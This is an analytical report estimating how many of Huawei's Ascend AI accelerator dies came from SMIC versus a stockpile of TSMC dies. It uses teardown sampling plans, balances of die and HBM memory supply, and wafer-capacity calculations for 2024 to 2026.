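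It is similarly hard to establish where the dies in Cambricon's accelerators were made. Patel and colleagues treat Cambricon as an SMIC customer that would receive more capacity if Huawei moved production to its own plants. They are probably right, because Cambricon has few other options, but this is evidence about who buys wafers. Observers once had equally good circumstantial reasons to believe that SMIC made the 910B. A cross-section of a recent Cambricon chip would be better evidence, and it would also help explain Huawei's dependence on TSMC in 2024 and 2025. If SMIC could make large AI dies for Cambricon, that dependence would look more like a choice to use up good stock than a sign that Huawei had no alternative.

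### A sampling plan that could answer the question

The number of chips a lab needs depends on what it wants to know. To prove that SMIC makes any 910-series dies, the lab needs to deliberately pick the chips most likely to contain them, but it needs a random sample to estimate SMIC's share.

| Aim | Chips to open | Approximate number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any SMIC-made die | Those with the latest package dates | 5 to 10 to start | One confirmed SMIC die is enough |
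| Date a switch between foundries | Each one halfway between the last known TSMC chip and the first known SMIC chip | 5 | The month of the switch, if it was clean |
| Estimate SMIC's share | Random chips from each quarter and type of buyer | 100 | A margin of about 10 percentage points |

Dating Huawei's switch from TSMC to SMIC dies takes few teardowns because each one halves the period in which the switch could have happened. Five teardowns narrow 24 months to less than one. The package date doesn't show when the foundry made the die, but it is the right date to use here because the aim is to learn what Huawei was putting into its products. The method fails if Huawei used dies from both foundries at the same time. A lab would notice this if a chip packaged earlier contained SMIC dies and one packaged later contained TSMC dies, and it would then have to open many chips from each quarter.

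To estimate the share of 910Cs with SMIC dies, a lab would divide production by quarter and by buyer, then weight each group by its size. Suppose it found SMIC dies in none of ten 910Cs from 2025 and in eight of ten from 2026. The simple average would be 40%, but the share would be 32% when weighted by the production estimates of 653,000 for 2025 and 430,000 for 2026.

Samples should come from Chinese cloud companies, government bodies and foreign customers, because Huawei may not supply them all from the same stock. It could, for example, reserve domestically made dies for state buyers who insist on them. Uko (2026), in *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, reports that Huawei plans to sell Ascend 950 systems in South Korea, and The Straits Times names Malaysia and Egypt as other markets Huawei is exploring. Samples from those countries would be easier to get than samples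 from Inner Mongolia, but they would show only what Huawei exports.

Labs could avoid cutting every chip. SMIC's and TSMC's standard cells have different dimensions, so the two foundries' versions of a die would have different layouts and perhaps different outlines. Once a lab had cut one of each, it might be able to sort other chips by X-raying the unopened packages or photographing the dies, and use the electron microscope only for doubtful cases. To measure the method's error rate, which nobody has published, the lab could mix in chips of known origin, such as a Kirin 9020 from SMIC, without telling the analysts which they were.

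Getting the chips is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, 100 chips would cost $2 million before any lab work. The total could be higher, because The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%. But a government trying to decide whether its export controls work could afford it.

The lab depends on owners for chips, and they have little reason to hand over scarce ones to be destroyed. If buyers holding a quarter of all the chips refused to take part, the upper bound on the share made elsewhere would stay at or above 25%, no matter how many of the other chips the lab opened.

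## Checking claims of domestic production against the total supply of dies and memory

A lab would need about 100 accelerators to measure SMIC's share of Huawei's dies directly. Without them, total die counts can still narrow the range. If Huawei's accelerators needed more dies than TSMC made for it, Chinese plants must have made most or all of the difference.

### Balancing the dies

Over any period, the dies Huawei obtained must equal the dies it used, lost or kept:

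Chinese-made dies + TSMC stock + newly diverted dies = dies in shipped accelerators + dies lost in packaging + dies left in inventory

Outsiders have estimates of shipments, packaging losses and the number of TSMC-made dies Huawei obtained (more than 2 million according to officials cited by CSIS, 2.9 million according to SemiAnalysis), but they don't know Huawei's inventory or SMIC's output. If there was no new diversion and Huawei used every TSMC die it had, subtracting those dies from the number needed to cover shipments and packaging losses gives the smallest number of Chinese-made dies that could explain the shipments.

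Patel and colleagues put shipments at 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two. The table assumes that the other 152,000 accelerators in 2025 were 910Bs. For 2024, they say only that most were 910Bs, so the share of 910Cs could be anywhere from zero to just under half.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
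| Accelerators shipped | 507,000 | 805,000 | 1.31 million |
| Dies inside them | 0.51–0.76 million | 1.46 million | 2.0–2.2 million |
| Dies used if 75% of packages survive | 0.68–1.01 million | 1.94 million | 2.6–3.0 million |

If the stock was 2.9 million dies, it would cover almost all of the total, and SMIC would have needed to supply at most about 60,000 dies in two years. If the stock was 2 million, SMIC would have needed to supply 0.6 to 1.0 million, or between a quarter and a third of the total. The few 910Cs that TechInsights opened can't show which stock figure is right.

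The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a stock of 2.9 million working dies and 75% packaging survival.

| Change | Chinese-made dies needed, 2024–25 |
|---|---|
| None | Up to 0.06 million |
| The stock was 2 million | 0.6–1.0 million |
| Only half of the 2.9 million dies worked | 1.2–1.5 million |
| All 910Bs survived packaging, and 75% of 910Cs | None |
| 60% of all packages survived | 0.4–0.8 million |
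| Huawei still had 500,000 dies at the end of 2025 | 0.2–0.6 million |
| Shipments matched Nvidia's estimates | Up to 0.4 million |

The estimate of SMIC's share depends most on how many of the 2.9 million dies in the stock worked. If only half did, SMIC would have supplied around half of Huawei's dies, or fewer if Huawei sold some of the defective ones with cores disabled.

If Patel and colleagues were right about how long Huawei's TSMC stock would last, Huawei probably still had some of it at the end of 2025, and SMIC dies must have made up for the unused ones. The balance also assumes that Huawei had the whole stock available at the start of 2024, so any of those dies it used in 2023 would raise SMIC's share.

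Nvidia's figures come from a report it gave the US government in 2025, when it was lobbying to sell more chips to China. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), Nvidia estimated that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025. The two-year total is close to SemiAnalysis's but only weakly confirms it, because Nvidia did no modelling of its own and drew on SemiAnalysis, CSIS and several banks.

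Any newly diverted foreign-made dies would reduce SMIC's share of the total supply. TSMC says it has stopped making the die that TechInsights found, so any new order would probably have needed a different design.

### The official figure of 200,000

The US government gave a much lower figure for 2025. In June of that year, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it was 200,000 chips. Days later, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, whether this was the government's formal projection and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's.

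Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Kessler replied that "Huawei's Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", and that most or all of the chips would go to companies in China. His figure is for Huawei's capacity to produce accelerators, not for sales or the whole Chinese industry.

Later accounts differed on what the 200,000 figure covered. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) applied it only to Huawei's Ascend chips, but Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises congressional hearings, gave it as China's chip production. In August the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Huawei would be able to "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000. No account of Kessler's answer specifies where the dies would come from.

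The figure of 200,000 was almost certainly too low if it covered every Ascend chip, whatever the source of its dies. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both estimate about four times as many for 2025. Huawei's revenue also suggests a higher number. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, or $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000. That is nearly the $40,000 Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's B300, a far faster chip. With 805,000 chips, the average would be about $9,300, which is more believable.

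If the 200,000 figure covered only accelerators with Chinese-made dies, as the House committee assumed, it fits the other estimates well. At a 75% packaging yield, that many accelerators would need between 270,000 dies (if all were 910Bs) and 530,000 (if all were 910Cs). The TSMC stock would then have had to supply the other 2.1 to 2.7 million dies used in 2024 and 2025, and that range lies between the CSIS and SemiAnalysis estimates of the stock's size. SMIC would have needed only 1,600 to 3,100 wafers a month at the 18% yield calculated earlier for this die. This meaning seems more likely, though its only direct support is the committee's paraphrase.

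Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" because SMIC had enough capacity to make many more. They argued that SMIC could produce more than a million dies as soon as early 2026 with as little as a single-digit percentage of its advanced lines. That share is roughly right if the million dies are a year's production. At 14 working dies per wafer, a million dies a year take about 5,900 wafers a month, just under 10% of the 60,000 they forecast for 2026. But a million dies make only 375,000 910Cs after packaging losses, and Kessler's figure was for 2025, not 2026.

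They also expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which does contradict the official figure, even if that figure covered only domestic dies. This would be about 2.5 million dies, nearly five times the most that 200,000 accelerators could use, and would take about 14,700 wafers a month. Together with the TSMC stock, it would have left Huawei with at least 2.4 million unused dies at the end of the year.

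It is hard to see why Huawei would have needed so many dies. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first, according to the House Select Committee on China. This would be odd if Huawei already had millions of spare dies, unless the government was making room for the new 950. In the Wire China article, Lennart Heim asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. His point is stronger for 2023 and 2024, when Huawei ordered the TSMC dies, than for 2025.

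#### Official estimates for 2026

The government doesn't appear to have published a formal update of the 200,000 figure. The closest thing is a Bloomberg report, quoted by the House committee, that the White House, in deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, considered estimates that Huawei's 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Even 2 million 910Cs would need about 31,000 wafers a month and 21 million HBM stacks, including packaging losses. Nvidia's own report estimated that SMIC would make just over 700,000 910Cs in total by the end of 2026 and reach a rate of 50,000 a month.

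Huizenga has since taken a much more sceptical view of domestic production. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, he said the TSMC dies were enough for 1.5 million of Huawei's most advanced chips, and public reporting leaves it unclear whether Huawei has made any AI chips without them.

Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites another estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Epoch AI rates a B300 at 6.75 times the peak speed of an Ascend 950 in a 4-bit format, so by that measure the range equals about 420,000 to 1.1 million 950s. Mistaking the B300 figures for a count of Huawei's chips would make its output appear to have fallen since 2025.

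### Memory as a second limit

Huawei also needs four HBM stacks for every 910-series logic die it uses. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between 2 December 2024, when the US announced controls, and the deadline for full compliance.

Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei gets all of them and every package works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages work, which reduces the total to about 1 million.

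Shipments set a minimum for SMIC's contribution to the 910 series, and the supply of foreign memory sets a maximum. At four stacks per die, 13 million stacks can serve 3.25 million dies. If TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies, there was foreign memory for only about 350,000 SMIC dies. If TSMC had supplied 2 million, there was enough for 1.25 million. Packaging losses don't change this, because a failed package normally wastes dies and memory in the same proportion.

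| TSMC stock | Minimum from SMIC, 2024–25 | Maximum from SMIC with 13 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million dies | 0–0.06 million | 0.35 million |
| 2.0 million dies | 0.6–1.0 million | 1.25 million |

The maximum assumes that Huawei used the TSMC dies before any others. It would be higher if Huawei had memory beyond the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI dates those stacks to the last months of 2024, so 910Bs sold earlier that year may have used memory bought before then. It also estimates, very tentatively, that memory smuggled in 2025 was enough for another 150,000 910Cs, or 300,000 dies. Without extra memory, most of the 2.5 million dies that Patel and colleagues credited to SMIC in 2025 could not have gone into accelerators. They said themselves that not all of the dies would become finished chips, because there wasn't enough HBM.

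#### Why more wafers may not mean more accelerators

Huawei's output depends on whichever part runs out first:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the assembly lines can process)

If memory runs out before dies do, a shipment forecast based on a wrong estimate of SMIC's capacity can still be right. For the same reason, low shipments don't prove that SMIC's capacity is low.

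Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that memory had become the limit on Ascend production. They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascend chips that year. With unlimited memory, they thought it could make more than 5 million 910Cs. The 5 million figure looks too high. It would require 10 million working dies, and they said Ascend needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. To get that many dies from those wafers in a year, the yield would have to be at least 52%, even with no packaging losses.

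Huawei had shipped 572,000 accelerators by the middle of 2026, according to the count cited by Global Times, so the forecast of fewer than 1 million for the year looks likely to be too low. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR around something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT could already make in large amounts. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei sells it for prefill, when a model reads its input, which depends less on memory speed than generating the reply does.

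The forecast holds up better for chips with HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 of those in 2026, still under a million. Of these, 430,000 are 910Cs, which use the rest of the foreign stockpile and some smuggled memory. The other 320,000 are 950DTs. Of those, 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM and the rest use smuggled HBM.

The figure of 240,000 depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher level only at the end of the year and that turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes five months. Together, these assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate by three quarters. If CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could make several times as many 950DTs without any improvement in SMIC's yield.

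The 430,000 910Cs and SemiAnalysis's shipments would together need more HBM than the estimated supply. They would use 3.8 to 4.1 million dies by the end of 2026, and so 15 to 16 million HBM stacks. The foreign stockpile and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 add up to about 14.5 million stacks, which would be too few even if Huawei got all of them. Either Huawei shipped fewer accelerators in 2024 and 2025 than SemiAnalysis estimated, or it had more memory, or it will make fewer 910Cs in 2026. Someone who adds up the dies alone would wrongly conclude that SMIC must have made around a million dies for the 910 series.

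### What the 2026 plans require of SMIC

Unless there has been a second diversion, the 950's dies have to come from Chinese plants. A wafer gives 51 working 950 dies at the defect density assumed earlier, and about 18 at twice that density. The table uses Epoch AI's production estimates and a 75% packaging yield. The 910C row assumes SMIC makes all the dies on its older N+2 process.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Dies needed | Wafers per month | Wafers per month at twice the defect density |
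|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 2.0 million | 3,300 | 9,300 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.85 million | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| Both 950s | 1.07 million | 2.85 million | 4,700 | 13,300 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 1.15 million | 6,700 | – |

The 950s would take less than a quarter of the 20,000 wafers a month that Nikkei's sources gave as an upper limit on China's output in early 2026. Even at twice the defect density, they would take about two-thirds. Other estimates are higher. *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, cites a Wall Street Journal report that China made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. For 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast 42,000 a month and SemiAnalysis forecast 60,000.

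Adding the rough estimates for 40 million phones (9,500 wafers) and Cambricon's target (5,200) brings the total to about 19,400 wafers a month, or 28,000 at the higher defect density. If SMIC also had to make every die for the 910Cs, the totals would be 26,000 and 35,000. Morgan Stanley's forecast is high enough for all four totals. Nikkei's figure is high enough only for the 19,400, unless SMIC made fewer phone chips.

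Annual averages also understate the capacity needed in peak months. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei shipped samples of the 950PR in January and expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. If SMIC processed all the wafers for the 950 within six months, it would have to process 9,300 a month, or almost 27,000 at twice the defect density.

The plan for 1.07 million domestic 950s is therefore plausible on wafer numbers. This is a weak test, because it would give the same result if TSMC had secretly made the dies. It only rules out the argument that SMIC couldn't have made them.

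Huawei can't make enough 950s, which is surprising if the chip needs so few wafers. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up. Tom's Hardware expected 750,000 950PRs to fall short of demand. UDN reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that a shortage of production capacity, particularly advanced manufacturing capacity, was the only problem with Chinese AI chips and would remain so through 2028.

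A shortage of HBM can explain the limit on the 950DT, which would need only 1,400 wafers a month, but not the limit on the 950PR if Epoch AI is right about that chip's memory. SMIC may have set up only a small part of its advanced capacity for N+3, or N+3 yields may be well below the 35% assumed here. Packaging could also be the limit, and demand may be enormous. Epoch AI's estimates assume that HBM remains the main limit through 2028, but Epoch AI notes that they become upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first. Liang's remarks make a shortage of logic dies more plausible for the 950PR than Epoch AI's model implies.

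Reports of production may confuse dies with accelerators. Epoch AI's 1.5 million units would contain 3 million logic dies, almost twice the 1.6 million dies that Bloomberg said Huawei planned for 2026. Huawei may have raised its plans, or some reports may be calling each die a chip. If the 1.07 million figure were for Ascend 950 dies rather than finished accelerators, SMIC would need only half as many wafers.

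The product mix is also uncertain. UDN relays a figure of about 750,000 for all 950s, while Epoch AI estimates that many for the 950PR alone. If the UDN figure is right and total shipments are still 1.5 million, the other 750,000 would be older chips. The foreign memory Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left would be enough for 750,000 910Bs, but not for that many 910Cs.

### The yield that would settle most of it

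The defect density of N+3 is the most important number for 2026. Outsiders might be able to learn it from the Kirin 9030, a phone chip that SMIC makes on N+3 and that is about the same size as the 137 mm² processor used earlier to estimate yields. The next table shows how many wafers a month 1.07 million 950s would need at different Kirin yields.

| Kirin 9030 yield | Defects per cm² | Working 950 dies per wafer | Wafers per month for the 950s |
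|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.26 | 51 | 4,700 |
| 49% | 0.52 | 18 | 13,300 |
| 34% | 0.78 | 6 | 38,000 |

At a 34% phone yield, the 950s would take almost all of the capacity that Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026, so Huawei could not also make tens of millions of phones. A reliable report of a yield that low would be good evidence that Huawei was making far fewer 950s than Epoch AI estimates or getting some of the dies elsewhere. Clustered defects and disabled cores would weaken this conclusion, but probably not enough to reverse it.
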